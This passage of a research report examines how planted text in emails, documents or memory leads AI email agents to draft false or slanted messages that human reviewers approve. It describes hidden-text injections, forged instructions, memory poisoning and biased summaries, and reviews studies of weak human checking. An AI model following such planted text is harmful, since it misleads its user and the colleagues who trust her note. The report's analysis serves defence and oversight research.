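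- Dilution is the share of drafts that weaken the user's view when she has explicitly taken the opposite side.

Seo and colleagues report results for two models, GPT-5.4 mini and the larger GPT-5.5, and drift was between 93.3% and 100% for both. Dilution was 60% for GPT-5.4 mini on brands and public figures, while for GPT-5.5 it ranged from 86.7% to 100%. GPT-5.5 was therefore worse than GPT-5.4 mini at defending a position its user had stated, despite being the more capable model.

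For summaries, the order was reversed. A favourable planted opinion influenced 73% to 100% of GPT-5.4 mini's summaries, depending on the topic. For GPT-5.5, the share fell to 50% on politics and 33.3% on celebrity rumours, so its resistance was only partial. A likely reason for the difference is that a source text constrains a summary, while a draft that gives an opinion has much less to constrain it. A manager who tested her agent on summaries could easily conclude that it would also be safe for drafting.

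Dilution is closely related to the slanted note. The manager might ask for a firm statement that the company disputes the 8,000 and get a draft that calls it a small query. When Seo and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for recommendations and opinions, 41.8% of its answers matched the side the attacker would have wanted even with a clean memory, and 91.0% did with the biased memory. These numbers probably do not transfer directly, because the study used matters of opinion and some drafts would probably have leaned towards the planted view without any attack.

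The model resisted planted claims somewhat better when it knew the facts. The researchers planted support for 200 well-known conspiracy claims about historical events, and GPT-5.5 went along with only 28%. When they replaced the famous names with invented ones, the figure rose to 63%. The manager's case is more like the invented names, because no model has learned from its training whether a particular company still disputes 8,000 with a particular supplier. However, her agent can read the purchasing record, while the agent in this test had no comparable source to check.

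Ordinary reading can have a similar effect. In a separate test, the agent read 30 real Reddit discussions in each of the four subject areas, saved a summary of each discussion, and then answered a question about its topic. When the agent's memory was empty, 45.0% of its answers showed the bias the researchers were looking for. The share rose to 55.0% after it saved a summary of all the comments, and to 73.3% after it saved only the biased ones. The samples were small and the results uneven. On celebrity topics, saving all the comments made the answers less biased. Still, the averages suggest that which comments an agent saves can affect how biased its answers are, even when nobody is attacking it.

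Seo and colleagues propose using a language model to check each new entry when an agent writes to its memory, and to reject those that could push the user's decisions in one direction. In their test, GPT-4.1 caught 82.1% of 7,000 planted entries and wrongly flagged 5.6% of 1,000 harmless comments. The test used entries from social media comments and did not cover the emails.

The filter's catch rate also varied widely by subject, from 98.4% of the entries about public figures to 69.3% of those about brands and 63.0% of those about politics. Praise for a supplier is most like the entries about brands, and the filter missed almost a third of those. The harmless comments were all neutral, so the false alarm rate might be higher for honest opinions, such as the manager's own view that a supplier is reliable. After the researchers reported the problem, an automated review indicated that OpenClaw's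 development version already marked memory entries that came from untrusted material and kept them out of permanent storage. As of August 2026, the released version did not have that protection.

An attacker can also reach an assistant's memory through a document, without a malicious add-on. One of the publicly documented attacks that Chang and colleagues review used a document about Albert Einstein that a user asked Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise. Copilot produced the summary and asked whether it had been helpful. The user's reply caused Copilot to store a malicious instruction, which affected its answers in later conversations.

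### What the benchmarks leave out

The supplier's attack is on-topic and changes only content, and in the last variant it also works through memory. A defence may do well in tests of each of these properties separately and still fail when they occur together, so Chang and colleagues examined which combinations existing benchmarks contain.

They labelled the attacks in nine benchmarks along their nine dimensions, each of which has two categories. There are 36 pairs of dimensions, each with four combinations of categories, for a total of 144 combinations. Of these, 19 appear in none of the benchmarks. Most of the missing combinations involve rarer categories, such as hidden text, attacks that wait for a condition, and attacks that change the agent's memory. Of the 36 combinations that pair two less common categories, 15 are missing.

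This count overstates how much the benchmarks cover, because a combination counts as covered if even one benchmark includes it, and looking only at pairs leaves out attacks that depend on three or more properties at once. A benchmark's size is also a poor guide to its coverage. LLMail-Inject, a collection from a public competition to attack an email assistant, has 208,095 different attacks, but they all belong to four scenarios that determine the attacker's goal.

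Even a benchmark with the right attacks can miss a false message if it doesn't score the text. The public competition described earlier mostly tested for harmful actions, and Gong and colleagues' tool-call checks don't cover free text. Choi and colleagues check final answers, but only for the specific items their attacks forged. Seo and colleagues judge whole email drafts, but only for the opinions they express. None of these four evaluations checks the body of a factual message to a fixed recipient against the records and reports how often planted text made it false. The success rates of several defences, covered in the section on safeguards, have the same limitation.

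### Cases outside the laboratory

Peer review has produced a case very similar to the supplier's. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions to language models in 17 manuscripts that researchers had posted online before publication. The instructions, some in white or tiny type, included requests for a positive review only. They targeted referees who let a model draft the report from the manuscript and then submit it as an independent judgement. The researchers could try to change the report's tone this way, though not who received it.

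This case is relevant to drafts because the referee's report goes to an editor or conference that relies on it. It is good evidence that people outside security research have tried to slant a message that someone else will send, but it doesn't show that they succeeded. Nikkei counted manuscripts with hidden text. It did not establish how many referees used a model, how many models followed the hidden instructions, or how many referees corrected the draft. The section on how closely people check what a model wrote discusses whether referees notice such text.

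Researchers attacked the other real products in this section to demonstrate a weakness, and those products gave their own users misleading summaries and answers. Chang and colleagues document six cases, including a data leak through a code repository and several attacks that made an agent run commands. In none of their descriptions does a person approve a misleading message to someone else. But they chose the six cases to show how much attacks can differ, so the absence of such an approval is weak evidence that such approvals are rare.

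Such cases would be hard to count anyway. The agent's log would look normal, because the planted text changed none of its actions. The company might discover the extra 8,000 when it next reconciled its accounts with the supplier. By then, the obvious explanation would be that the manager made a mistake.

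## Why a misleading draft can look right to its reviewer

The manager would have made an understandable mistake. The draft shows her the recipient, the subject and the exact words of the note, but not the purchasing record or the supplier's thread, which contains the planted text. She could therefore miss an error that is only noticeable when the draft is compared with those sources.

### Three classes of error

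A reviewer can spot some errors from the draft alone. For example, a manager can see that "The supplier has invoiced 48,000 and we dispute 8,000, so 48,000 is payable" doesn't add up. She can also spot a request that the finance lead confirm bank details on a linked page, because she knows she never asked for one. An attacker who understands the business has good reason to avoid both errors.

A reviewer can catch other errors only by comparing the draft with its sources. "The dispute is settled and 48,000 is due" is clear and consistent but wrong, and the manager would have to open the purchasing record to find the figure of 40,000. She would also have to open it to notice that a note about the invoice leaves out the dispute, unless she remembered it. To discover that the email from her director was forged, she would have to check her own mail program, which would show only the supplier's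 message.

Catching the remaining errors requires a check outside the material, because an untrusted source itself states the falsehood. Suppose the company withheld the 8,000 because part of the order never arrived. The supplier now writes that the missing goods reached the warehouse on Monday. This is a lie, but the warehouse is a week behind with its entries, so the purchasing record doesn't yet show whether the goods arrived. The agent drafts, "The missing goods arrived on Monday, so we expect to release the remaining 8,000." The manager could read the entire thread and record without finding anything against this, so someone has to call the warehouse to check.

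Adding "The supplier says" would make the sentence accurate, but the manager still wouldn't know whether the goods were there.

*An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a small laboratory test of an Outlook add-in that Gibney built for the security company Forcepoint to summarise emails with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. He gave it two versions of an email that looked almost identical on screen, one of which contained hidden text. All ten summaries of the clean version included a person's name and a deadline of 21 August. All ten summaries of the altered version left out both and gave a false date and a false invoice amount more than five times the real one, and none hinted that the email contained conflicting details.

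Gibney used one message, one model and no protective measures, and he chose the setting that makes the model's answers vary least. The ten runs are therefore closer to one result repeated than to ten independent ones. They still illustrate how a false summary can give its reader no reason to open the email, where the real amount was in plain view, because the summaries did not mix true and false details in a way that might have looked odd.

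Hidden text also complicates checking a draft against its sources. A person who opened Gibney's email would see only the real amount. A program that compared the summary with everything the model had received would also find the false amount, and might mark it as supported by the source.

### What exact display leaves open

If the software sends only the exact text on the approval screen, the finance lead receives the same note the manager saw, but that note can still be wrong.

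A manager who decides from the screen alone has only the body *b* and her own knowledge *k*. Suppose the agent reports that 48,000 is due. In one situation the report is correct because her director has dropped the objection. In another it is false and results from planted text. If nobody has told her about the director's decision, *b* and *k* are identical in both situations, so she has no basis for treating the notes differently. She will either send the false note or hold back the correct one.

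If she opens the purchasing record and the thread, she can also use *t* and *x*, and can then tell these two situations apart. She cannot do the same for the missing goods, because the draft, the thread and the record are identical whether the goods arrived on Monday or the supplier invented the delivery. However carefully she reads them, she needs a fact from somewhere else to know which happened.

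### When the agent explains its own draft

A cautious manager might ask the agent why it thinks 48,000 is due. The agent would probably give a sensible answer, such as "The latest messages in the thread confirm that the dispute is settled." The model produces this answer from the same request, record and thread as the draft, so it is not a second piece of evidence, although it looks like one. Any planted text that misled the model when it wrote the draft is still there and can mislead it again when it writes the explanation.

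The explanation is useful if it points the reviewer to something she can check. "See the email of 3 March" gives her a claim she can test by opening that email. If she accepts the explanation because it is detailed and confidently worded, she may be worse off than she would be without it, because it gives her a reason to stop checking.

OWASP (2025), an open community that publishes security guidance, calls this problem "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" and lists it ninth among the ten most important risks of AI agents. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to the list. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) summarize the problem in their announcement of the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*: "Confident, polished explanations misled human operators into approving harmful actions." Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* defines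 it a little more broadly, as the abuse of user trust and authority bias to obtain unsafe approvals or sensitive information. Authority bias is the tendency to believe a source because it seems expert or official.

The supplier's attack would fall under more than one entry on the list. Planted text that redirects the agent is "Agent Goal Hijack", and a biased memory is "Memory & Context Poisoning". Human-Agent Trust Exploitation comes after these, when the manager relies on what the agent has produced. OWASP's short description fits her case, except that the harm is in the note's wording and not in the action she approves, which is sending a note to a colleague. If the draft is convincing enough, the attacker may not need an explanation.

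OWASP's entry on Human-Agent Trust Exploitation is better evidence that specialists take the problem seriously than that it is common. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten risks reflect real incidents, but they name an example for only six, and this risk is not among them.

### How a draft influences the person reading it

Odd phrasing used to expose fraudulent emails, and many people still look for it. An agent removes this clue because its model rewrites the content of the supplier's planted text, however clumsy, in the manager's usual tone and puts it where she expects a sentence about the dispute. She has less reason to pause the more the note resembles one she might have written.

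The drafted figure may also mislead the manager through anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay close to a number they have already seen. If she had to write the note herself, she would need to find out how much was payable. With a draft in front of her, she is more likely to ask whether 48,000 seems right, and it does, because it is the total on the invoice. This explanation is plausible, but none of the experiments described below tested it with a drafted figure.

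There is better evidence on how readily people defer to an AI's judgement. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether arrays of 12 faces were more sad or more happy. After answering, they saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They did so in 32.72% of trials when the AI disagreed with them but only 0.3% when it agreed, a difference too large for second thoughts alone to explain.

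So people kept their own answer in about two thirds of the disagreements. But the participants had an advantage over the manager, because they had given their own answer before they saw the AI's. If she hasn't worked out the amount before she reads the draft, she has no figure of her own to compare with it. The section on how closely people check a model's writing covers automation bias (the broader tendency to accept a machine's output too readily) and how often reviewers detect errors.

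Urgency makes the reviewer less likely to check a misleading draft. A draft that ends "Please pay today to keep deliveries moving" puts pressure on the manager as well as the finance lead, because she reads it first. If she believes deliveries are at risk, she may feel she can't spare the two minutes it would take to open the purchasing record.

### Experiments with biased writing assistants

Several experiments have tested whether a biased assistant changes what people write and think. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes the best documented of these, in which 1,506 people in the United States were asked to write a short online post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. The other two had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For one of these groups,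 the researchers had secretly set the assistant to argue that social media is good, and for the other, that it is bad. Participants could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for another or ignore it. The model was GPT-3, which is now very old.

500 independent judges then labelled the opinions expressed in each sentence of the posts. Compared with the unaided group, people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant, so the effect did not come mainly from people accepting whole sentences without thinking.

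The assistant also affected what people said they believed. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, which is small but not trivial for a task of about six minutes.

Few participants noticed the bias. Only 10% of those whose view the assistant supported recognised that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose view it contradicted. More than half of the second group still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Most people in both groups thought the assistant was knowledgeable. These comparisons are approximate because Jakesch and colleagues asked about participants' earlier opinions only after the task, when the assistant might already have affected their answers.

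The assistant had more influence on people who wrote quickly. On a scale from −1 to 1, it moved the opinion in the posts by 0.38 among those who took less than 160 seconds and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. The researchers didn't assign these times, so hurried writers may have differed in other ways, such as caring less about the subject. The result still fits the concern about urgency, and it suggests that taking longer reduces the influence but doesn't remove it.

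Some of the same researchers later worked on a larger project. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) report two experiments with 2,582 participants, who wrote about important social issues with biased AI suggestions. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The opinions participants expressed in their writing and in a later survey both moved towards the AI's position, and most participants were unaware of the bias. *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The news aggregator Particle, in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale, but this figure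 is second-hand.

According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, telling participants about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift in their attitudes. A general warning on an approval screen that AI can make mistakes might therefore do little. However, the suggestions also affected participants more than arguments they simply read. The manager reads a finished draft, so the weaker effect arguably applies to her, at least until she starts editing.

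An assistant can have a slant even when no attacker is involved. *IssueBench* (2025) combines 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates based on real requests for writing help. It uses the resulting 2.49 million prompts to measure how models lean on each issue. Because it tests only models, it can show that a slant exists but not that users adopt it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a detailed understanding of how biased suggestions bring new ideas into a person's writing.

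All the experiments with human writers measured opinions, not whether people approve emails that an injection has altered. The manager could look up the amount payable in a purchasing record, but no such record can settle whether social media is good for society. *Sneaky*, in Science News Explores, suggests that the influence may not matter much when AI completes simple emails, which seems right for a note about lunch. For the supplier's note, the experiments are most relevant to the slanted version with the correct figures, because the manager can't look up the right tone and may come to think of the dispute as the draft presents it.

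### Why the recipient believes it

If the manager approves the false note, she unknowingly misleads the finance lead too, and the attacker doesn't have to do anything more. The finance lead would be suspicious of an email from the supplier claiming that the dispute was settled, because the supplier wants the money. He has no such reason to doubt the manager, so he takes the same claim from her as the company's position.

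The manager's approval has given the claim an authority that the supplier could not have given it. Security engineers call a similar problem the confused deputy. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) describes a version in which a user tricks an agent with more privileges than he has into using them on his behalf. Here the manager is a deputy too, because she can speak for the company and the supplier has got his sentence into her note.

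The usual precautions against fraudulent email don't help the finance lead. The message comes from his colleague's account, so checks on the sender's identity will pass. If he calls to ask whether she sent it, she will truthfully say yes. He would have to ask something more specific, such as who agreed to drop the objection and when. Colleagues rarely ask each other such questions about a routine note, and if she answered from the draft, she would repeat its error.

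The manager and the finance lead may also each assume that someone else has done the checking. The manager assumes, correctly, that the agent has read the purchasing record. The finance lead assumes that the manager has read it too. He may not know that an agent wrote the note, so he may not realize that she could have approved it in ten seconds.

The slanted version could also change what the finance lead thinks of the manager. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines whether readers get a distorted view of a writer and her opinions, as well as how the text changes. It covers AI writing assistance in general, but the same question applies to planted text. If the finance lead reads that the dispute is "a small query", he gets a false impression of the manager's opinion, and he may stop defending the 8,000 because he believes she has lost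 interest in it.

### What a reviewer who knows the business can catch

The manager may still catch a misleading draft, because she may know things that a filter with access to only the thread and the draft does not. If she refused the 8,000 herself, she will stop at once at "The dispute is settled", however smoothly it reads. She might know that her director never settles disputes by email, or that this supplier always calls a late delivery a misunderstanding. She could even catch the lie about the missing goods if she walked through the warehouse on Tuesday and saw the empty shelf.

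In the notation above, the reply depends on *k*. Her knowledge helps if she would have known something different had the draft been true. Knowing the supplier's habits is useful, but knowing that the dispute was open this morning is much more useful. Her knowledge must also come from a source the attacker cannot write to. If she believes the dispute is nearly over because of an earlier summary of the same thread, the false note will only confirm that belief.

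The experiments give this reply limited support. People who had already formed an answer about the faces usually kept it, and writers whose views the assistant contradicted noticed its bias three times as often as those whose views it supported. Even so, most of the writers it contradicted missed the bias, and having a view about social media is much less help in spotting a problem than remembering that one refused an invoice.

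People often delegate reading because they don't know what the material contains, which makes a false claim in the draft hard for them to spot. A manager with 60 open orders, for example, asks for a status note on the one she has lost track of. An attacker can also choose a claim that would be news to her. "The dispute was settled this morning" doesn't conflict with anything she remembers from last week, and it would seem plausible even if she knows the business well, because disputes do get settled.

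## How closely people check what a model wrote

A manager who approves a false note either did not check the draft, checked it but missed the error, or noticed the error and sent the note anyway. Researchers have studied these failures mostly with program code and web pages. Teachers and conference organisers have produced some rougher evidence by hiding instructions in texts they suspected people would give to a model.

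### The probability of stopping a bad draft

The probability that a reviewer stops a bad draft is the product of three others:

*P*(stopped) = *P*(inspects) × *P*(notices, if inspecting) × *P*(acts, if noticing)

Inspecting means more than a glance. The reviewer reads closely enough to question what the draft says, or she opens a source. Acting means that she corrects the draft or holds it back. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the three values are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9:

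0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27

Of every 100 bad drafts, this reviewer stops 27 and sends 73. She sends 40 without inspecting them, 30 after inspecting them and missing the error, and 3 after noticing that something was wrong. Most bad drafts go out even though she inspects more than half of them and almost always acts on what she notices.

The product also shows the limits of improving only one stage. If she inspected every draft, she would still stop only 45% of the bad ones. If she instead noticed every error in the drafts she inspected, she would stop 54%.

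The chance that a reviewer catches an error depends heavily on the error. A manager who opens the purchasing record will probably notice the false 48,000, but she could not detect the supplier's lie about the missing goods from any of her sources. A single catch rate for human review therefore averages over errors that vary widely in how hard they are to catch, and an attacker can choose which kind to introduce.

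The attacker can also try more than once. If the reviewer had an independent 27% chance of stopping each bad draft, at least one of two bad drafts would go out 93% of the time. But trying twice is also risky for the attacker, because she would stop at least one of them 47% of the time, and a manager who has caught one false claim about a supplier has good reason to reread the whole thread.

These probabilities are hard to measure from ordinary use. A developer can count how often users approve an agent's requests, but can learn little from that count about how well they check. Suppose 10 of 1,000 drafts are bad and reviewers never reject a good one. A perfect reviewer approves 99% of the drafts, the reviewer in the example approves 99.7%, and someone who clicks without reading approves 100%. A researcher can tell these people apart only by knowing which drafts were bad, which usually means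 planting the errors.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Approval fatigue occurs when an agent asks for permission so often that its user stops checking closely what they approve. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) give both as reasons why having a human reviewer does not guarantee reliable review.

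Fatigue mainly makes the manager less likely to inspect a draft. After approving forty routine notes, she is less likely to open the purchasing record for the next one. If she does look, automation bias mainly makes her less likely to notice an error. She might open the thread, feel unsure whether the supplier's email resolves anything, and accept the agent's reading despite her doubt. The same bias could stop her from acting if she decides that the agent must have seen a message she missed.

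Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent's user has two jobs at once. The manager wants the note finished, but she is also supposed to stop it from going out if it is wrong. They also cite studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. So when a product attaches links to the emails behind an answer, the links may reassure a manager who doesn't open them, even though they help one who does.

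Relying on an agent can also slowly reduce what the manager knows. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does, the less practice and awareness its operator keeps for the moment when it fails. The previous section used *k* for what the manager knows independently of the draft. If she once read every supplier thread herself, *k* included the state of each dispute. After a year of reading only the agent's summaries, she knows less, and much of what she knows comes from the agent. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper applies research on other kinds of automation to agents, so it makes this decline plausible but doesn't measure it for email.

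However, checking less is often sensible. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less closely when little was at stake, when they were short of time, or when the system had done well so far. One of them said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." If 99 drafts in 100 are accurate and mistakes are easy to correct, comparing every draft with its sources would waste most of the time the agent saves. But checking less only works if the manager can see which drafts need a closer look, and she can't when an error is planted in an otherwise ordinary status note.

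### An experiment with errors that passed the tests

After the interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran a controlled experiment, published in October 2026, with results that can be counted at each stage of review. The 36 participants, who all had at least basic knowledge of Python, each used an AI coding agent to complete six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it was wrong and failed an automatic check, with a comment that pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement.

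Participants had to pass the check before handing in their work. The instructions said it covered only basic functionality and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent.

The researchers have usable outcomes for 71 tasks with a silent defect. Participants fixed 28 of these defects, or 39%.

| Stage | Tasks | Share of the stage before |
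|---|---|---|
| Silent defect present | 71 | |
| Participant did more than the compulsory check | 65 | 92% |
| Participant recognised the defect | 32 | 49% |
| Participant fixed it | 28 | 88% |

The 32 recognised defects are the 30 that the researchers traced through targeted checks, plus two that participants found and fixed in other ways.

The rates of noticing and acting are close to the illustrative 0.5 and 0.9. The inspection rate is far above 0.6, which is not surprising for people in a laboratory wearing glasses that recorded where they looked. With only 60% inspection and the same rates of noticing and acting, they would have stopped about 26% of the defects.

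Most of the failures happened after the participant began checking but before they recognised the defect. In 23 tasks, the participant's checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In 40, the participant tested something that the task's requirements made risky. Of those 40 tests, 35 produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five cases the participant looked at that evidence and did not realise what it meant.

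One task shows how a reasonable check can miss an error. The agent had to write code that kept a running total of a member's charges, and the defective version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither running the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge necessarily revealed this. A test with one charge and an equal refund did, because the total should have been zero. The purchasing manager could make a similar mistake by checking the 48,000 against the invoice. The figure matches, but only the purchasing record shows how much of it the company has agreed to pay.

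Participants could not tell from their own confidence that they had missed a defect. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects that remained. Time spent was a better sign, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This does not show that a compulsory delay would help, because someone who finds a defect also needs time to repair it.

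Knowing the subject appeared to help. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects and intermediate programmers 39.1%, but even advanced programmers fixed only 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, however. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same holds for email, knowing the suppliers would help a manager more than knowing the software, as the previous section suggested.

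#### What a recent mistake does to attention

Participants improved during the session, fixing 10 of 36 silent defects in the first three tasks and 18 of 35 in the last three, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. They recognised more of the defects, and the statistical tests support this improvement better than any change in the kind of check they chose. The share who went beyond the compulsory check stayed at about 92%. One participant reported suspecting a trap in the later questions because of the results.

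The purchasing manager rarely gets such results. After approving the false 48,000, she would probably go on to the next draft believing she had reviewed the last one properly.

Participants also seemed to check more closely after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the pattern suggestive. If the pattern is real, people reviewing email drafts would rarely benefit from this added attention, because the draft before a planted one is nearly always fine. In the experiment, four of every six outputs were defective, and few people would keep using an email agent that failed that often.

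The overall figure of 39% depends on the choice of tasks. Success ranged from 8% on the hardest silent defect to 75% on the easiest, so a different selection could have produced almost any average between them. The order of the stages applies to email better than the percentages do. Nearly everyone in the experiment did some checking, and the common failure was checking something that could not reveal the error.

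### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

In the coding experiment, the agent itself introduced the error. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied manipulation by an outside party. A dark pattern is a web design that steers people into something they would not otherwise choose, such as a pre-ticked consent box or an extra item slipped into the shopping cart. The researchers built mock shopping, social media and video sites, each with one of 16 dark patterns.

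The 22 participants did eight tasks themselves. In another eight, they supervised Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites on a user's behalf. They watched recordings of the agent, so everyone who supervised a given task saw the same behaviour. Letting the recording run counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement. Nobody told them the study was about manipulation.

Supervision helped more often than it hurt. Tang and colleagues write that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent, but their results table shows an improvement in only ten. It shows a perfect score with and without supervision in four tasks and a worse result with supervision in two.

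In an earlier phase, the researchers let Operator work without a supervisor. It avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask for confirmation in the other five. Human supervisors did worst on those same five tasks.

| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Preselected option | 33.3% | 80.0% |
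| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Unnecessary registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

So an agent that asks for help at the right moments can still get poor answers. Each percentage is rough because it comes from only about 11 people, but the supervisors avoided at least 90% of the manipulations in every other task.

The supervisors' main method would not help the purchasing manager much. They often stopped a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and so avoided some manipulations without recognising them. A content-only manipulation produces no unexpected action for her to notice. Supervisors in the study also lost little by stopping a task, whereas a manager who discarded every draft that made her uneasy would soon be writing most of her own notes.

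Supervision also narrowed what people looked at. Participants said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone. Several had looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." A draft can narrow attention in the same way. The manager checks the sentences in front of her, so if the agent left the dispute out of the note because of the planted text, she has no sentence about it to check.

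Thirteen participants said they had to guess why the agent made its choices. Tang and colleagues think this guessing used up attention the participants could have spent on the page. They suggest showing supervisors which parts of a page the agent inspected and what it flagged. The section on redesigning the approval step covers experiments with such displays.

The manipulations in this study targeted people. The supervisors could see the manipulations and the agent's whole sequence of actions on the screen, while the purchasing manager sees only the draft.

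### Messages, essays and referee reports

Biro and colleagues studied a task closer to the manager's in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, some with errors the researchers had inserted. The doctors missed many of the errors and sent some of the faulty drafts unedited. They had the professional knowledge to judge the drafts, which suggests that expertise alone is not a reliable safeguard. However, no real patients were waiting for replies, and no attacker had chosen the errors to agree with a misleading source.

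Outside the laboratory, some people may hand in a model's text without reading it at all. In July 2026, Jason Gibson, a history professor at Alcorn State University in Mississippi, described hiding an instruction in white text in a midterm assignment on the Industrial Revolution. It asked for a nonsensical mention of Madagascar, and a student who copied the assignment into a chatbot would copy the instruction too. According to TechSpot's *Professor's invisible prompt trap catches 32 students cheating on their midterm* (2026), 32 of 35 students in two classes handed in answers with such a mention, including one that ended a discussion of technology and social inequality with "Madagascar purple bicycle whispers to the ceiling."

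Detecting these errors did not require checking a source, because anyone who read the answer would have seen that the sentence did not belong there. SuperTalk's *Alcorn State professor uses hidden method to catch 32 students using AI* quotes Gibson as saying it was "more than obvious" that the students had not proofread. Even if the other three students had all used a chatbot and deleted the sentence, only 3 of the 35 students would have removed it.

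At least one of the 32 had noticed it, though. Notebookcheck reports that a student successfully contested her grade because she had seen the instruction in her browser's dark mode and taken it for part of the assignment. She saw no reason to act because the planted text had the authority of the professor's assignment, much as a forged email from the manager's director would have authority for the manager.

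The numbers come from Gibson's own videos, and he had no comparison group, so we don't know, for example, how many students would leave an equally absurd sentence in an essay that a classmate had written for them. His students also had an unusual motive, since many presumably wanted to avoid the work of the assignment, including reading the answer. The case is mostly evidence about *P*(inspects) in the formula, and provides very little evidence about how well people notice errors when they do read.

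A second history professor, Will Teague of Angelo State University in Texas, told NPR (2025) that he had used a hidden instruction asking for a Marxist slant. This is closer to the slanted note, in which the supplier's patience gets unearned praise. A student could read a Marxist account of a historical event without finding anything absurd in it. She would need to know the material, or at least what the assignment had asked for, to see that something had changed.

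#### Referees who used a model against the rules

In the cases Nikkei reported, authors used hidden text to try to influence referees' reports. The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used the same technique to catch referees. They hid instructions in all the submitted papers so that a report written by a model could be identified. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that this identified hundreds of referees who had used AI when they were not supposed to.

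In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organisers' own account, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) say that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because of these violations. The rejected papers belonged to the conference's own referees. Agarwal and colleagues give the number of these referees as 398 in one version of the account and 506 in another.

Referees who broke the rules had much to lose and good reason to remove signs of a model from their reports, yet hundreds submitted reports that gave them away. The organisers' count doesn't show how often experts fail to read what they sign, because it leaves out an unknown number of referees who used a model but spotted the telltale text and deleted it.

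The referees who got caught are also a selected group. ICML's *LLM Policy* had two versions, one that barred language models from every stage of reviewing and one that permitted some uses, and these referees had used a model where the rules forbade it. People who break a rule to save time may well read less carefully than a manager who uses an agent with her company's approval. Some of the referees may have read the whole report and seen nothing wrong, since a telltale phrase that suits a referee report is much harder to spot than a mention of a purple bicycle.

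If a report lacks the telltale text, that is little evidence that the referee wrote or checked it, because the model may have ignored the instruction. A referee who never looked at the model's report would then appear as careful as one who wrote every word. In a Wharton test, researchers added instructions to papers telling models to award full marks, and these had little or no effect on the scores in most of the conditions tested.

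Some researchers criticize the use of hidden instructions. One of them, Atito, found such an instruction in the version of her own paper that another conference, NeurIPS, had prepared for review. She told The Transmitter that people blame reviewers too much because reviewers are "the visible point of failure". The same is true of the purchasing manager, whose name is on the note.

### From these studies to the manager's note

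No one in these studies reviewed an email draft that planted text had altered, so the results apply only partly to the manager. Some differences favour her. A status note is a few lines long, and she can check the 8,000 against the purchasing record in a minute or two, whereas a programmer had to devise a test that would expose the defect and then interpret the result. She is also dealing with her own company's money, while one programmer said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem worth much effort.

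Other differences favour the attacker. The researchers chose silent defects that were hard to see but did not surround them with supporting evidence, whereas a supplier can write an entire thread that agrees with his false figure. He can also wait until the manager has a long queue of drafts, such as at the end of the quarter. He needs only one note to succeed, while an experiment averages over dozens of tasks.

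Whether the manager notices the false figure depends almost entirely on whether she opens the right record. The record won't help her detect the slant in the note, and Jakesch and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect that she will notice it.

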